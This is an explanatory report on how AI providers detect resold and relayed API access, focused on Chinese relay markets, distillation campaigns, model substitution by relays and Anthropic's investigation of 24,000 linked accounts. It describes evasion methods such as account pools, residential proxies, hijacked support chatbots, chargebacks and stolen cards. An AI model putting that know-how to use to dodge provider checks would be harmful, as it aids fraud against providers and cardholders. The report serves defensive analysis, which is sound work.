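# Detecting resold and proxied access to AI models through usage logs and customer checks

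## What a provider can and cannot see when access is resold

A provider is any company that sells access to an AI model over the internet, whether it built the model or hosts it for the developer. Providers do not sell to everyone. Anthropic, the American company behind the Claude models, leaves China off its list of supported countries, and since September 2025 it has also refused companies controlled by a Chinese parent company, wherever they operate. Resellers get around such limits by buying access through an acceptable account and passing it on to people the provider would have turned away. This section examines whether the provider can tell that the account holder is not the real user, and whether it can tell where the real user is.

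Detecting resale is much easier than finding the person behind it, mostly because of which information a request contains.

Anthropic's *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025) makes the case for keeping some customers out. It argues that Chinese law can compel companies to share data or cooperate with intelligence services, so applications they build on Claude could end up serving the military. Anthropic also worries that distillation, the training of one model on the outputs of another, would help Chinese developers catch up.

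### Accounts, keys and logs

Businesses mostly reach a model through an application programming interface (API), which lets their own software send requests and receive answers. The customer opens an account with a name, an email address and a means of payment. The provider then issues a key, a long secret string that the software attaches to every request so that the provider knows whom to bill. The provider charges by the token, a fragment of text about the size of a short word. Anyone who holds the key can spend on the account, which makes resale easy.

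A request to a model contains little information. The sample request in OpenAI's *Safety best practices*, a guide for developers who build on the GPT models, contains a key, the model's name, the text, a limit on the length of the answer and a code for the individual user. OpenAI recommends the code but does not require it. Without it, the only way to tell apart the people using one account from the request alone is through clues in the text.

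For each request, the provider logs the account, time, network address, model, number of tokens and, if it keeps it, the text. By default, OpenAI holds prompts and responses for up to 30 days in logs that it uses to look for abuse, but approved customers can have their text left out. Billing records and usage statistics are handled separately, so they still show a customer's activity when the text isn't kept.

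The other source of knowledge is the know-your-customer (KYC) check, which verifies who a customer is. Allison and Triolo (2024), in *Know-Your-Customer Is Coming for the Cloud*, trace the idea to banks, which vet customers to catch money laundering. A thorough check also identifies the beneficial owner, the person or company that ultimately owns or controls the customer. But even a perfectly accurate check on the account holder will not reveal whether the end customer, meaning whoever writes the requests and uses the answers, is somebody else.

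### One request, sent twice

Suppose a programmer in Chengdu wants a model to find a bug in a piece of code. She first sends the request directly, using an account she kept from a year of work in Toronto. She then sends the same request through a relay, a server that forwards customers' requests through its own accounts. Chinese developers call such a server a "transfer station." The table compares the two log entries, whose details are invented for illustration.

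| In the provider's log | Sent directly | Sent through a relay |
|---|---|---|
| Account | Hers, opened in Toronto | One of the relay's, in another name |
| Payment | Her Canadian card | A card that the relay's operator or supplier controls |
| Network address | Chengdu | A server in Singapore |
| Other requests on the account | A few dozen a day, all hers | Thousands a day, from many strangers |
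| Text of the request | Her code and her question | Her code and her question |

If she connects directly, the provider can refuse her on the basis of her network address alone. It can't do this when she uses a relay, because it sees the relay's address instead of hers (Qian, 2026, *How to Buy Cheap Claude Tokens in China*). The relay's operator takes her payment, receives her connection and can read her text, but has a commercial interest in keeping all of this information from the provider.

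The bottom row needs a qualification because some relays quietly send the request to a cheaper model and relabel the answer. If the cheaper model belongs to the same provider, the log still holds her text, but under a model she did not choose. If it belongs to another company, the provider she meant to reach has no log entry for her request.

### Four kinds of signal

*Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a report from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, sorts the available evidence into four kinds. Prompt signals come from the customer's requests and the model's responses. Identity signals include the API key, the email address, the payment method and the age of the account. Network signals include the IP address, whether it belongs to a company or a household, and whether it matches the country on the account. Behavioural signals emerge over time and include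 the volume of requests, templates that recur across many accounts, and a sudden switch to a new model on the day of its release.

A provider sees nearly all of a direct customer's identity, network and behavioural signals, as well as their prompts. A relay replaces the identity and network signals, and it makes the behavioural signals harder to interpret by mixing requests from many unrelated people. The provider still receives the prompts, because the model needs them to respond.

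CNAS argues that the behaviour a provider can still see is weak evidence, because relays carry so much ordinary coding and translation that providers cannot reliably tell the mixture from normal use. Yet the same report relies on campaigns that providers did detect through relays. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) suggests how both can be true. It reproduces a typical prompt from these campaigns, which asks the model to act as an expert data analyst and to reason transparently, as any consultant might. Anthropic's investigators saw the pattern only when variations arrived tens of thousands of times across hundreds of coordinated accounts, all aimed at the same narrow skill. CNAS's pessimism therefore seems right for a single account but too strong for a provider that can compare many accounts.

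Prompt signals work best against distillation, where someone wants a large amount of one kind of output. A programmer in Chengdu who wants her code fixed sends prompts much like any other programmer's, so they won't form a suspicious template however many she sends.

A provider must store records to compare activity across accounts, but banks, hospitals and law firms often insist, for privacy, that it keep none of their text. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* argues that checking each exchange and discarding it at once is not enough, because serious misuse can spread over many sessions and accounts. From June 2026 the company therefore required that prompts and answers for its strongest models be kept for 30 days. Anthropic's *Covered Models* extends the rule to Claude Fable 5.2, released in November, with a temporary exemption for eligible companies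 while Anthropic rolls out a system that keeps the stored text in the customer's own cloud.

OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) maintains the company's promise not to retain text for eligible customers. It also previews automated checks that look across related exchanges and report only the type and severity of a problem to OpenAI's staff.

A new account under a made-up identity is unlikely to be approved for zero retention, but a stolen key could come from a company that already has approval. Anthropic lists stolen business credentials among the abuses that are hard to catch without monitoring traffic. When customers reach a model through a cloud platform such as Amazon's or Microsoft's, which also hosts other developers' models, the model's developer may not have the logs.

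### Five arrangements that look alike

Many people using one account is the most visible sign of resale, but a large part of the legitimate business also works this way. Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* allow customers to build products on Claude for their own users, so a tutoring service with ten thousand pupils may run on a single account. The same terms forbid customers to resell Claude itself without Anthropic's express approval. Whether a service counts as a product or merely passes through access to Claude depends on the contract, so a provider cannot determine this from usage logs alone.

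Authorised resale is the simplest kind of legitimate use to tell apart from unauthorised resale. An authorised reseller has the provider's permission to sell on the access it buys. Its account shows the same heavy, varied traffic from people the provider has never met, but the provider can check its own contracts to confirm that the resale is allowed.

An aggregator is an openly run service, such as OpenRouter, that gives its customers one connection to many providers' models. Developers use aggregators to compare prices and to keep working when one provider goes down. CNAS observes that an aggregator can present its own credentials and network origin to the provider, so a Chinese company's request through OpenRouter looks like any other OpenRouter request. An aggregator can also split one customer's requests among several providers, so that no provider sees the full volume. Unlike the operator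 of an illicit relay, an aggregator does not set out to hide its customers. It holds the records that would link each request to a customer, but CNAS notes that it has no obligation to share them.

Some aggregators send the provider a partial substitute for the customer's identity. OpenRouter uses a developer's label for each user to make a hashed identity, a code that does not reveal the original label, and sends it to the provider. Vercel's *AI Gateway Safety Identifiers* describes a similar code for the company's gateway. These codes let a provider tell end customers apart but contain no names or countries. According to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*, American agencies warned in September 2026 that Chinese developers had sent requests through aggregators that remove identifying data.

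A company's internal gateway looks nearly the same to the provider as resale, even though no one is reselling access. The company runs a server that collects its employees' requests and sends them under one key, usually to control spending. The provider sees one address, many different writers and, if the company has offices abroad, activity at all hours. Free software is available for this, and whoever runs it controls all its records, so the provider has no outside party to ask about who is using the gateway.

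Resellers can also share out subscriptions that charge a flat monthly fee, which for a heavy user is far less than paying by the token. Qian describes sellers who split one $200 plan among several people and give each an hourly quota. Anthropic bars individual subscribers from reselling the service, and OpenAI's business agreement limits each end-user account to one person. The provider sees one account used from several network addresses for many hours a day. A consultant who travels and leaves an automated coding job running overnight in a hotel would produce much the same pattern.

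The last arrangement is a relay that runs on fraudulent or stolen accounts. Its operator commonly spreads requests across many accounts, known as an account pool. A better identity check might stop a fraudulent account, which has a false or borrowed identity, but a stolen account belongs to a real company that passed every check honestly. If the company's staff keep using the account while the thief's customers use it too, the log mixes legitimate and illegitimate requests under one key.

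A provider that acts on the general appearance of these accounts will therefore flag some legitimate customers. The number depends on how common each arrangement is among the provider's customers, and outsiders have little evidence about that.

User codes matter for stopping abuse as well as for enforcing regional limits. OpenAI's *Safety checks* explains that the company can block a single user's code when it is highly confident of a violation, and that the whole organisation can lose access after repeated violations. A code therefore lets the provider stop one abusive user without cutting off everyone else on the account. If the access is relayed, the provider can only close the account, and according to Qian the operator can set up a replacement within hours, so the person who made the dangerous request can continue. Somebody seeking help with a weapon could also split the inquiry over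 several relayed accounts so that each part looks innocent, whether or not they live in a restricted region.

### Four findings of rising difficulty

Reports of "detected" resale can mean quite different things. It helps to separate four findings, each of which needs evidence that the one above it does not supply:

1. Resale: somebody other than the account holder is using this account.
2. Common operator: one party runs these accounts together.
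3. Barred region: the end customer is in a place that the provider does not serve.
4. Named company: the end customer is a particular, identified organisation.

A provider can identify resale from a single account's log, after checking the contract to rule out permitted arrangements. That finding is often all it needs to act. Anthropic reserves the right to suspend a customer it reasonably believes is breaking its resale rule, and it doesn't need to know who the end customer was.

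To show that several accounts have the same operator, the provider has to compare them. Anthropic cites shared payment methods, identical patterns and coordinated timing as signs of a common operator, and reports one network that ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once. A payment card shared by supposedly unrelated customers is much stronger evidence than identical text, because popular software may send the same built-in instructions from thousands of unrelated customers' accounts.

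Neither finding shows that the end customer is in a barred region. The relay's address shows only where the relay is. CNAS scanned the internet for relay software and found it disproportionately in Hong Kong and Singapore, but blocking Singapore would cut off many legitimate businesses. The language of a prompt is also weak evidence of location, since people write Chinese in Singapore and Vancouver too. The remaining evidence is indirect and consists of the hours at which people work, details in the text, and information that the provider's software sends back from the user's computer.

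Ownership rules complicate the order of findings. If a Chinese group owns most of a company in Singapore, Anthropic refuses to serve that company even though its staff and network address are in a permitted country. The provider must therefore identify the company, supposedly the hardest finding, before it can know that the restriction applies.

A provider can still identify the company behind the requests. Anthropic attributed three campaigns to the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, each with what it called high confidence. It used network addresses, request metadata, signs of shared infrastructure and, in some cases, reports from other companies that had seen the same actors. In Moonshot's case, the metadata matched the public profiles of senior staff. Anthropic described this evidence but did not publish the records, so outsiders cannot fully check the attributions.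 The text of a request can also help identify a company, because a programmer who wants the company's code repaired has to send some of it, and that code may point to its owner.

But identifying a customer this way accounts only for the traffic that matches that customer. The network of 20,000 accounts mixed distillation with requests from unrelated customers, so after identifying one laboratory, the provider still knows very little about the rest.

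## China's market in relayed access to US models

The relay the programmer in Chengdu used belongs to a large market that operates mostly in the open. Qian, a research associate at the Oxford China Policy Lab, studied it through public discussions, desk research and informal conversations. Relays advertise on GitHub, Taobao, Twitter and Telegram, and developers keep public lists that rank the better-known ones by price and uptime. Customers pay in yuan through WeChat or Alipay, so they need neither a foreign bank card nor a VPN.

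Without seeing any provider's logs, outsiders can count the servers in this market, compare prices, measure how much data moves and test what customers receive. They can't learn what the customers want the models for, and they can only partly establish how much of the traffic reaches the advertised model.

American officials talk about relays mainly as a tool of Chinese AI developers. In an April 2026 memo, the White House accused Chinese entities of using tens of thousands of proxy accounts to distil American models. A 2026 advisory from the NSA, CISA and FBI, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies*, also describes relays as a gray market that serves these developers. Qian thinks this account leaves out most of the customers. Professors, students, hobbyists and programmers use relays because they want better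 tools, and they would keep many relays in business even if no laboratory were buying. CNAS, which worries much more about distillation, agrees that this broad customer base sustains the infrastructure. Neither estimates the laboratories' share of the traffic, and a few heavy buyers could account for a lot of it.

### Suppliers, operators and buyers

Qian describes a supply chain in which most participants never deal with each other directly. On the supply side, account merchants register accounts in bulk or acquire them from other people. Separate businesses provide foreign phone numbers for sign-up codes, sell ways to pay abroad, or recruit people to pass identity checks. Other specialists study the provider's software to notice when its detection methods change.

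The operator buys these ingredients and runs the relay. Most of the work is keeping it going, which means replacing accounts before the provider flags them, spreading requests across the account pool and adapting whenever the provider changes its checks.

The buyers include individual programmers, companies that send internal work through a relay, and developers who build the model into their own products. Some buyers are resellers who purchase access wholesale and repackage it on Taobao. In that case the relay's operator may not know who the end customer is, and the operator's records might name only the reseller.

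Hardly anyone runs the whole chain, so shutting down one operator changes little. If a provider closes an operator's accounts, the operator buys replacements from merchants who also supply its competitors. If the operator quits, the merchants still have their stock, and the customers pick another relay from the public lists. CNAS found one large relay that lists a "ban cost" among its ordinary operating expenses.

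An operator therefore loses money on a banned account only if the ban comes before the account has paid for itself. In a made-up example, an account costs $20 and brings in $5 a day after other expenses. The operator recovers the $20 in four days, so a ban on the second day causes a loss, but a ban on the tenth still leaves a profit. This suggests that a provider gains more from finding accounts quickly than from finding nearly all of them eventually. However, a provider that acts after two days has less evidence and will close more legitimate accounts by mistake.

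Team Cymru, a company that sells internet threat intelligence, provides some independent evidence for this division of labour. Its researchers found 26 commercial sponsors on the public page of a popular free program for running relays, according to Help Net Security's *80,000 relay servers help users in China slip past U.S. AI region bans* (2026). Fifteen sell relayed access to models. Seven sell residential proxies, which send traffic through household internet connections so that it looks like a home user's. Two sell accounts, one delivers network traffic for relays, and one resells image and video generation. The list covers only companies that want to advertise, so it can't show the relative size of each trade, but it does show that separate firms sell these services.

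If many relay operators buy accounts from the same few merchants, each merchant's accounts might share traces of how they were created, such as a payment method or a registration pattern. A provider that recognised one merchant's accounts could then close them at several relays at once. It's unclear how concentrated the supply of accounts is, so it's hard to say how much this would achieve.

Chinese law also puts some pressure on the market. AI services in China must file with the authorities and pass a security assessment, which relays generally haven't done. Qian reports that small relays mostly go unpunished but that the risk of punishment grows with the size of the business. Some sellers have grown large anyway. CNAS found that the top reseller of Claude access on Chinese shopping platforms had completed more than 50,000 transactions.

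### How the price falls to a tenth

Relays commonly charge one yuan (about 14 US cents) for tokens that would cost a dollar from the provider, a saving of roughly 86%. Qian puts the saving at 70% to 90%, with some offers as low as a twentieth of the official price. Reputable relays charge more. According to *Why are the tokens so cheap in China?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, the most reputable relays charge $7.50 per million output tokens for Claude Opus 4.8, while the Chinese model GLM-5.2 costs $4.20. The post argues that Chinese developers have to keep their prices low partly because they compete with relayed American models.

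Chinese developers explain the discounts with the phrase "one fish, three meals", meaning that an operator earns money from the same customer in three ways.

The first is to obtain access for less than the official price and sell it at a markup. Operators collect the free credit given to new accounts, which Qian puts at $5 per Anthropic account. They also buy other customers' unused quota, use corporate and educational discounts, and split flat-rate subscriptions among several people. Willison (2026), summarising an investigation by Matt Lenhard, adds two more methods. Some resellers send requests through companies' poorly protected customer-support chatbots, so the company running the chatbot pays for them. Others pay by card and later have the payment reversed.

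Accounts bought with stolen cards cost the operator almost nothing. Qian says their share of the supply is difficult to verify. That share matters to providers because a relay that uses discounts and spare quota still pays for its tokens, whereas the provider or a bank bears the loss when a relay uses stolen cards.

These sources would also look different in a provider's logs. Farmed free credit should appear as many new accounts that each spend a few dollars and stop. Resold quota should appear as an established customer whose use suddenly grows. A hijacked support chatbot should appear as an honest company's account where the questions have shifted from refunds and deliveries to Python programming. A provider that searched only for new accounts with suspicious payment details would miss the last two, and closing the chatbot's account would punish the company whose chatbot was hijacked.

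The second way to make money is to deliver less than the customer paid for. Besides swapping in a cheaper model, an operator can bill for more tokens than the customer used. Some overbilling is a side effect of switching accounts. Providers charge much less for text they have recently processed for the same account, so when an operator keeps moving a customer's requests between accounts, the customer repeatedly pays the full rate for the same text. Qian says outsiders can't easily tell this from deliberate padding.

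In *What the Middleman Delivers*, Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) sent identical requests to 20 relays and to the official services. Five relays reported between 4,200 and 60,000 more input tokens than the official service did. Six relays showed customers their balance before and after a request, and all six charged the listed price for the tokens they reported, to the cent. One of those six had reported extra tokens and charged for them. The researchers couldn't tell whether the relays had added text to the requests or only changed the count.

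Padding requests with extra tokens can cancel a discount. If a customer sends a 1,000-token request at a tenth of the official price and 4,200 tokens are added, she pays for 5,200 tokens and saves about half instead of nine tenths. If 60,000 tokens are added, she pays about six times the official price. A programmer who sends 100,000 tokens of code at a time would hardly notice the smaller addition. Advertised prices are therefore of little use for estimating what relayed access costs without knowing the length of the requests.

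### Whether relays sell their customers' logs

The third alleged source of income is the customers' text. A relay's operator can store every request and answer. Logs from coding assistants are especially useful for training because they contain real engineering problems, the steps the model took and solutions that a human checked. Several Chinese developers have said that the cheap tokens are only meant to attract customers and that the profit comes from the logs. Qian repeats this claim but calls it unverified, because nobody has established whether operators systematically collect and sell logs, or to whom.

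The evidence has grown since then, but it still doesn't show that relays sell their users' conversations. Global Times' *China's top state security authority warns of privacy and data risks* reports that China's Ministry of State Security warned in June 2026 that some relays may keep users' data without permission and resell it to model developers for training. The ministry has good access to the facts, but the newspaper's account names no relay and gives no example. Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026), drawing on Bloomberg's reporting, says that foreign actors have bought logs of conversations that third parties held through legitimate accounts. This supports the existence of buyers, but the sellers may not be relays, since a software company with a legitimate account could also sell its logs.

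Qian also points to several public datasets of Claude Opus 4.6's reasoning on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and data. The datasets' sources are unclear. Relays may have supplied them, but anyone with an account could also have collected them over time.

She argues that an operator needs income from selling logs to charge as little as a tenth or a twentieth of the official price. This seems too strong. An operator could also charge that little by using stolen accounts or passing off a small model as a famous one, since both cost almost nothing. A very low price therefore doesn't prove that the operator is selling data.

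If log sales do happen on a large scale, they would undermine providers' best method against distillation, which is to spot similar prompts across many accounts. A model developer who buys logs doesn't need to send any prompts. The prompts in the logs come from programmers who were fixing their own code, so nothing in them would look like an attempt to copy a model.

### Counting relays from outside

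Team Cymru published its count of relays in September 2026. The company used internet scans to identify servers running relay software. It then used traffic data to see which addresses had connected to some of those servers and how much data went in each direction. The traffic data did not show the content of those exchanges.

Team Cymru confirmed 10,867 relays in eight days of scanning data, and the total later passed 80,000. The first 10,867 were spread across 457 networks, and no hosting company accounted for more than about 11% of them. A provider that blocked the largest host would therefore miss roughly nine in ten of those relays and cut off every legitimate customer with a server there.

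The researchers then examined one cluster of 304 relays that a few US hosting companies were running on rented servers. Over eight days in late August, more than 4,000 addresses in China and Hong Kong connected to the cluster, uploading about 14 terabytes and downloading more than 7. The traffic data can reveal the Chinese side of the connection because it covers traffic into the relays, which never appears in the provider's logs.

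This is strong evidence that people in China use these relays, but weaker evidence of how many do, since an office or a university may share one address and a single person may use several. Help Net Security also gives only a combined figure for China and Hong Kong, although Hong Kong is a separate case for policy purposes.

Seventeen relays sent traffic directly to Anthropic. They uploaded about 81 gigabytes and downloaded about 1.4, a ratio of 58 to 1. Team Cymru said the volume could be consistent with large-scale automated querying, but that it could not confirm distillation without seeing the prompts and answers.

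The ratio of uploads to downloads isn't in itself evidence of distillation rather than ordinary programming. A coding assistant typically sends the relevant files and the conversation so far with each new step, and it may get back only a few changed lines, so uploads are much larger than downloads. Collecting a model's long explanations as training data would, if anything, make downloads a larger share of the traffic. But the ratio doesn't rule out distillation either, because a laboratory that used Claude to grade another model's work would send long texts and receive short verdicts.

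The 81 gigabytes that went straight to Anthropic are also far less than the 14 terabytes that customers uploaded to the cluster. Some of the rest may have gone to other providers, to Anthropic's models on a cloud platform, or to a second relay. Some may have reached Anthropic through residential proxies, and some may have gone to a cheap model that the customer hadn't chosen. Traffic volumes alone don't show how much each of these accounts for.

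Team Cymru gave the relays' addresses to the affected AI companies. A provider can check its logs against such a list to find accounts with requests from a known relay. That should work for relays like the seventeen, which connect directly. It would fail when a relay sends requests from a different address than the one its customers connect to, and seven of the 26 sponsors sell a service that makes this possible. The list will also go out of date quickly, because operators can rent a new server in minutes and the old address may pass to an innocent company.

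CNAS used Shodan, a search engine for internet-connected devices, to scan for two free programs that relay operators commonly use, and found them concentrated in Hong Kong and Singapore. It compared their locations with those of similar open-source tools, which helps account for the large number of servers of every kind in both cities. CNAS published no count, so the scan shows where relays cluster but not how many exist.

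Qian saw a sign of relay and VPN use in the providers' own statistics, in which Singapore led the world in Claude use per person in April 2026. Singapore's wealth and its many software companies and regional headquarters would also help to explain that ranking, and the figure doesn't show how much each factor contributes.

The two scans barely overlap. Of the first 10,867 relays that Team Cymru confirmed, all but 58 ran one of two programs that CNAS did not search for. The 80,000 could therefore leave out a large part of the market.

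The count could also overstate the market. It counts servers, and one business may run dozens. Some Chinese developers run relays for their own use because they don't trust commercial operators with their text. Relays also open and close constantly, and Help Net Security does not say whether all 80,000 were running at the same time. The figure shows that the software is very widespread, but it doesn't measure the number of businesses or how much American AI reaches China.

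### Following the payments

Chainalysis, a company that traces cryptocurrency payments, surveyed 100 relays for *How Chinese AI Proxy Services Gain Access to U.S. Models* (2026) and found that 40% accepted cryptocurrency as well as ordinary money. Most of those relays took stablecoins, digital tokens whose value follows a currency such as the dollar. Many cryptocurrencies record each payment in a public ledger, so outsiders can see amounts and dates and sometimes work out who controls a wallet.

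Chainalysis found that payments from wallets it suspects are linked to China rise above their normal level in the days after an American company releases a new model. It suggests that buyers are rushing to use the new capabilities, but acknowledges that it cannot confirm the cause from the data. The rise could come from laboratories that want to copy the new model, or from thousands of programmers who read about the launch and want to try it. Knowing whether the increase came from a few large payments or many small ones would help distinguish these explanations.

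The company sells tracing to governments and businesses, so it has a commercial reason to present cryptocurrency as important to this trade. Its own survey suggests a more modest role, since 60 of the 100 relays took no cryptocurrency. Payments through WeChat and Alipay don't appear in a public ledger. Tracing also covers only the customer's payment to the relay. The provider receives a separate payment from the account holder, so it would need other evidence to connect a suspicious wallet to a particular account.

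### When the advertised model never arrives

All of these counts rest on the assumption that relays provide the models they advertise. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested that assumption in *Real Money, Fake Models*. The researchers, most of them at the CISPA Helmholtz Center for Information Security in Germany, began with the published code behind papers from two AI conferences in 2024. They found 92 projects that used language models through an API, 21 of which sent requests to an unofficial relay. By searching GitHub for the same addresses, they identified 17 relays whose addresses appeared in the code of 187 research papers. Individuals without a verifiable identity ran 15 of the 17. Four had closed by the time the researchers finished writing.

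Eleven of the 17 used free relay software, mainly the two programs in CNAS's scan. Team Cymru's count could therefore have left out most of the relays that academics were using.

The researchers tested three popular relays in detail. On a set of medical exam questions, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash answered 83.82% correctly through the official service, while what was supposed to be the same model scored about 37% through the relays. The researchers also used model fingerprinting, which compares a model's answers to carefully chosen questions with the typical answers of known models. They tested eight models at each relay. Of the 24 combinations, 11 (45.83%) failed, and another three differed substantially from the official model without failing outright.

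The test results apply to only three relays, though Qian cites the study as an audit of 17. The researchers warn against extending the results to the other 14. Two of the eight models came from the Chinese company DeepSeek, and none was a version of Claude, so the failure rate doesn't measure access to American models specifically. A poor score can also result from something other than a swapped model, such as an unstable server. A fingerprint that matches a different model is better evidence of a swap, but it isn't proof and doesn't show what the operator intended.

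Wu and colleagues tested relayed access to Claude Opus 5 and GPT-6 Astra, using questions that the official model usually answers correctly and cheaper models often get wrong. They asked each question five times through each relay and compared the results with official answers from the same period. Seven of the ten discounted relays gave noticeably different results for at least one model, compared with two of the ten that charged the official price or more. At the worst discounted relay, 41% of the Opus answers were correct, against 100% from Anthropic's own service.

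With only 20 relays, the difference between the price groups could be chance. If price made no difference, a gap at least this large would occur about 7% of the time. When the tests were repeated 11 to 18 days later, six relays stood out in both rounds, but seven of 35 combinations of relay and model had gained or lost a flag.

A relay that passed the test might still be swapping some answers. To measure the test's sensitivity, Wu and colleagues mixed official answers with answers from cheaper models. When a quarter of the answers were substitutes, the test detected the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5 in place of Opus in every trial, but detected GPT-6 Luna in place of GPT-6 Astra, its more expensive relative, in only 4% of trials. An operator who occasionally substitutes a close relative would probably go undetected. The trials also somewhat favored the test, because the researchers had chosen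 its questions using the same cheaper models.

The 20 relays all had English-language websites and took credit cards or PayPal, and the researchers sent their requests from the United States. The sample therefore leaves out much of what a programmer in Chengdu would find on Taobao. There is no obvious reason to expect sellers in the Chinese-language market to be more honest, and the Ministry of State Security warned about the same kind of swapping, but the seven-in-ten rate may not hold there.

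The two studies still make it very likely that counts of relays overstate real access to the advertised models, though by an unknown amount. Multiplying 80,000 by 45.83% would not give a valid estimate, because the relays in the two studies were not a random sample and many of them delivered the right model at least part of the time. The effect on restricted access also depends on which model a relay substitutes. A customer in China who gets Haiku instead of Opus is still using an Anthropic model against Anthropic's rules, though a weaker one, whereas no restricted access has taken place if the substitute is a Chinese model.

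Selling customers a substitute model probably reduces ordinary users' access to the real one more than it reduces access for the well-equipped laboratories that most worry American officials. A student may notice only that the answers seem slightly worse than usual. According to the NSA, CISA and FBI, Chinese AI companies run sophisticated checks on the quality of the answers they collect to detect countermeasures by the provider. Similar checks would also catch a crude substitution.

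Researchers who relied on a relay may have reported results for GPT-5 that came from another model. Zhang and colleagues found that relayed models' scores for harmful answers ranged from about 0.23 points below the official model's to nearly twice as high. Safety studies conducted through such a relay could make the official model look safer or more dangerous than it is.

### Buying access to find the accounts

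Both teams of researchers bought access as ordinary customers. A provider could do the same and learn far more, because it has the logs of the accounts that relays use. It could buy a few dollars' worth of tokens from a relay, send a request that contains a unique phrase and search its logs for that phrase. The account that sent the request would belong to the relay's pool, whatever name and address it used. Repeated purchases would reveal more of the pool, and the provider could then look for payment methods or registration details that the accounts share.

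None of the studies of this market describes a provider making test purchases from relays. Team Cymru shared addresses with AI companies, and Zhang and colleagues reported their findings to the official providers, who partly acknowledged them. CNAS makes a related recommendation, that American companies jointly pay for security tests of their own platforms, but this doesn't involve buying from relays. Providers may well make test purchases secretly, since an operator who knew about them could start screening new customers.

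The method is better than the signals in ordinary logs at telling relays apart from services that resemble them. A tutoring service's traffic may look like a relay's, but it is unlikely to contain a phrase that the provider sent through a relay an hour earlier.

The developer would still have to find out who owns the account before closing it. The phrase might turn up on a stolen account or in a company's hijacked support chatbot, in which case the developer should warn the owner and replace the key. If the phrase doesn't turn up, the relay might have sent the request to another company's model, or to the right model on a cloud platform whose logs the developer can't search. The search also works only on accounts whose text the provider keeps.

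Each purchase exposes only the account that handled it. A provider could make real progress against a pool of a few dozen accounts in an afternoon, but for a network like the one Anthropic reported, with more than 20,000 accounts, it would need either very many purchases or a shared trait that links the first few accounts to the rest. Meanwhile, the operator can buy replacements from the same merchants as before.

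## Anthropic's investigation of 24,000 accounts

On February 23, 2026, Anthropic reported that DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges (a request and its answer) with Claude. The three companies went through relays, so account details alone would not have identified them, but Anthropic's logs contained enough shared traits to link thousands of accounts. The report is among the fullest public descriptions of a log audit that identified the customers behind resold access.

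The investigation gives fairly strong evidence that comparing accounts can expose a large customer behind a relay. Anthropic published much less about how often the comparison is wrong and how much it misses. Its later figures suggest that finding a campaign doesn't always stop it.

### What gave each company away

DeepSeek's campaign was the smallest, at over 150,000 exchanges. Its accounts sent synchronised traffic in identical patterns and shared payment methods. Anthropic interpreted this as load balancing, or spreading work over many accounts so that it finishes sooner, continues if an account is banned, and attracts less attention.

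The requests also had unusual purposes. Some asked Claude to imagine the reasoning behind a finished answer and write it out step by step, which produces worked examples for training another model. Others had Claude grade answers against a rubric, so that the grades could be used to train another model. Claude also rewrote politically sensitive questions so that they would pass Chinese censorship. Anthropic used metadata, the information sent with a request besides its text, to identify specific researchers at DeepSeek.

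Moonshot's campaign involved over 3.4 million exchanges through hundreds of accounts of several types. Anthropic says this variety made the campaign harder to recognise as one operation, presumably because accounts opened in different ways share fewer details. Anthropic linked the campaign to Moonshot because the metadata matched the public profiles of the company's senior staff.

MiniMax accounted for about four fifths of the total, with over 13 million exchanges. Anthropic identified MiniMax from metadata and signs of shared infrastructure, then checked the campaign's timing against the company's public product roadmap. Anthropic noticed the campaign while it was still running. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

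The quick switch is weak evidence on its own, since ordinary programmers also switch quickly to new models. The match with Moonshot's staff is much better evidence of who was using Claude, but it doesn't establish why. A senior engineer who paid a relay for access to Claude to fix a bug might leave the same metadata as one who was collecting training data. To show distillation by a named company, a provider needs requests that reveal both the sender and the purpose.

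Anthropic doesn't say what the metadata contained or how many of the 16 million exchanges included it. It seems unlikely that every request could be traced to an employee, so the totals probably include many exchanges that Anthropic attributed to a company because they resembled others with a clearer link to it.

### About 670 exchanges each

Sixteen million exchanges over 24,000 accounts is about 670 per account, or 22 a day if spread over a month. A coding assistant sends a new request at each step of a task, so a programmer using one could easily exceed that in an afternoon. A limit low enough to catch the average account in these campaigns would also catch many paying customers.

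Traffic varied around the average of 670 exchanges per account. If Moonshot had only hundreds of accounts, they averaged at least 3,400 exchanges each and the remaining accounts averaged fewer than 600, assuming the companies didn't share accounts. The 670 also counts only the traffic that Anthropic attributed to the three companies, so an account that served other people too would have shown more traffic.

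Counting tokens instead of requests helps only a little. CNAS cites an estimate by Nathan Lambert, a researcher at the Allen Institute for AI, that the 16 million exchanges contained 150 to 400 billion tokens, which is roughly 9,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange. These are long exchanges, but a programmer who sends several files with a question can reach the same length.

### From single accounts to a group

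Anthropic hasn't published its procedure for linking accounts, but the clues it names suggest that a provider can start such a search with a trait that unrelated customers rarely share.

Suppose accounts A and B paid with the same card, someone opened B and C ten minutes apart from the same home internet connection, and C and D start and stop sending requests at the same second every day. These links connect all four accounts, even though A and D have nothing in common. A provider that repeats this search across all its customers can group the linked accounts.

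The provider can then compare the requests within each group. Suppose one customer in 200 uses a particular template for data analysis. Among 50 unrelated customers, the provider would usually find the template once or not at all. If 40 of the 50 accounts in a group use it, coincidence is not a realistic explanation, even though each of the 40 looks like an ordinary analyst's account. The provider can also start with a repeated template and compare the payment details of everyone who sent it.

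Providers can also start from accounts they have already banned. Anthropic's September 2026 report *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* describes an account opened with a randomly generated email address shortly before it was used. The operator logged in through proxies that a banned account farm had also used. Within days, the account had relayed tens of thousands of messages between Claude and more than a dozen unrelated customers.

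Chains of links can also include innocent people. Two strangers may use the same VPN server or buy virtual cards from the same company. If the provider gives that coincidence as much weight as a shared card number, it groups an honest customer, and anyone linked to that customer, with a pool of fraudulent accounts.

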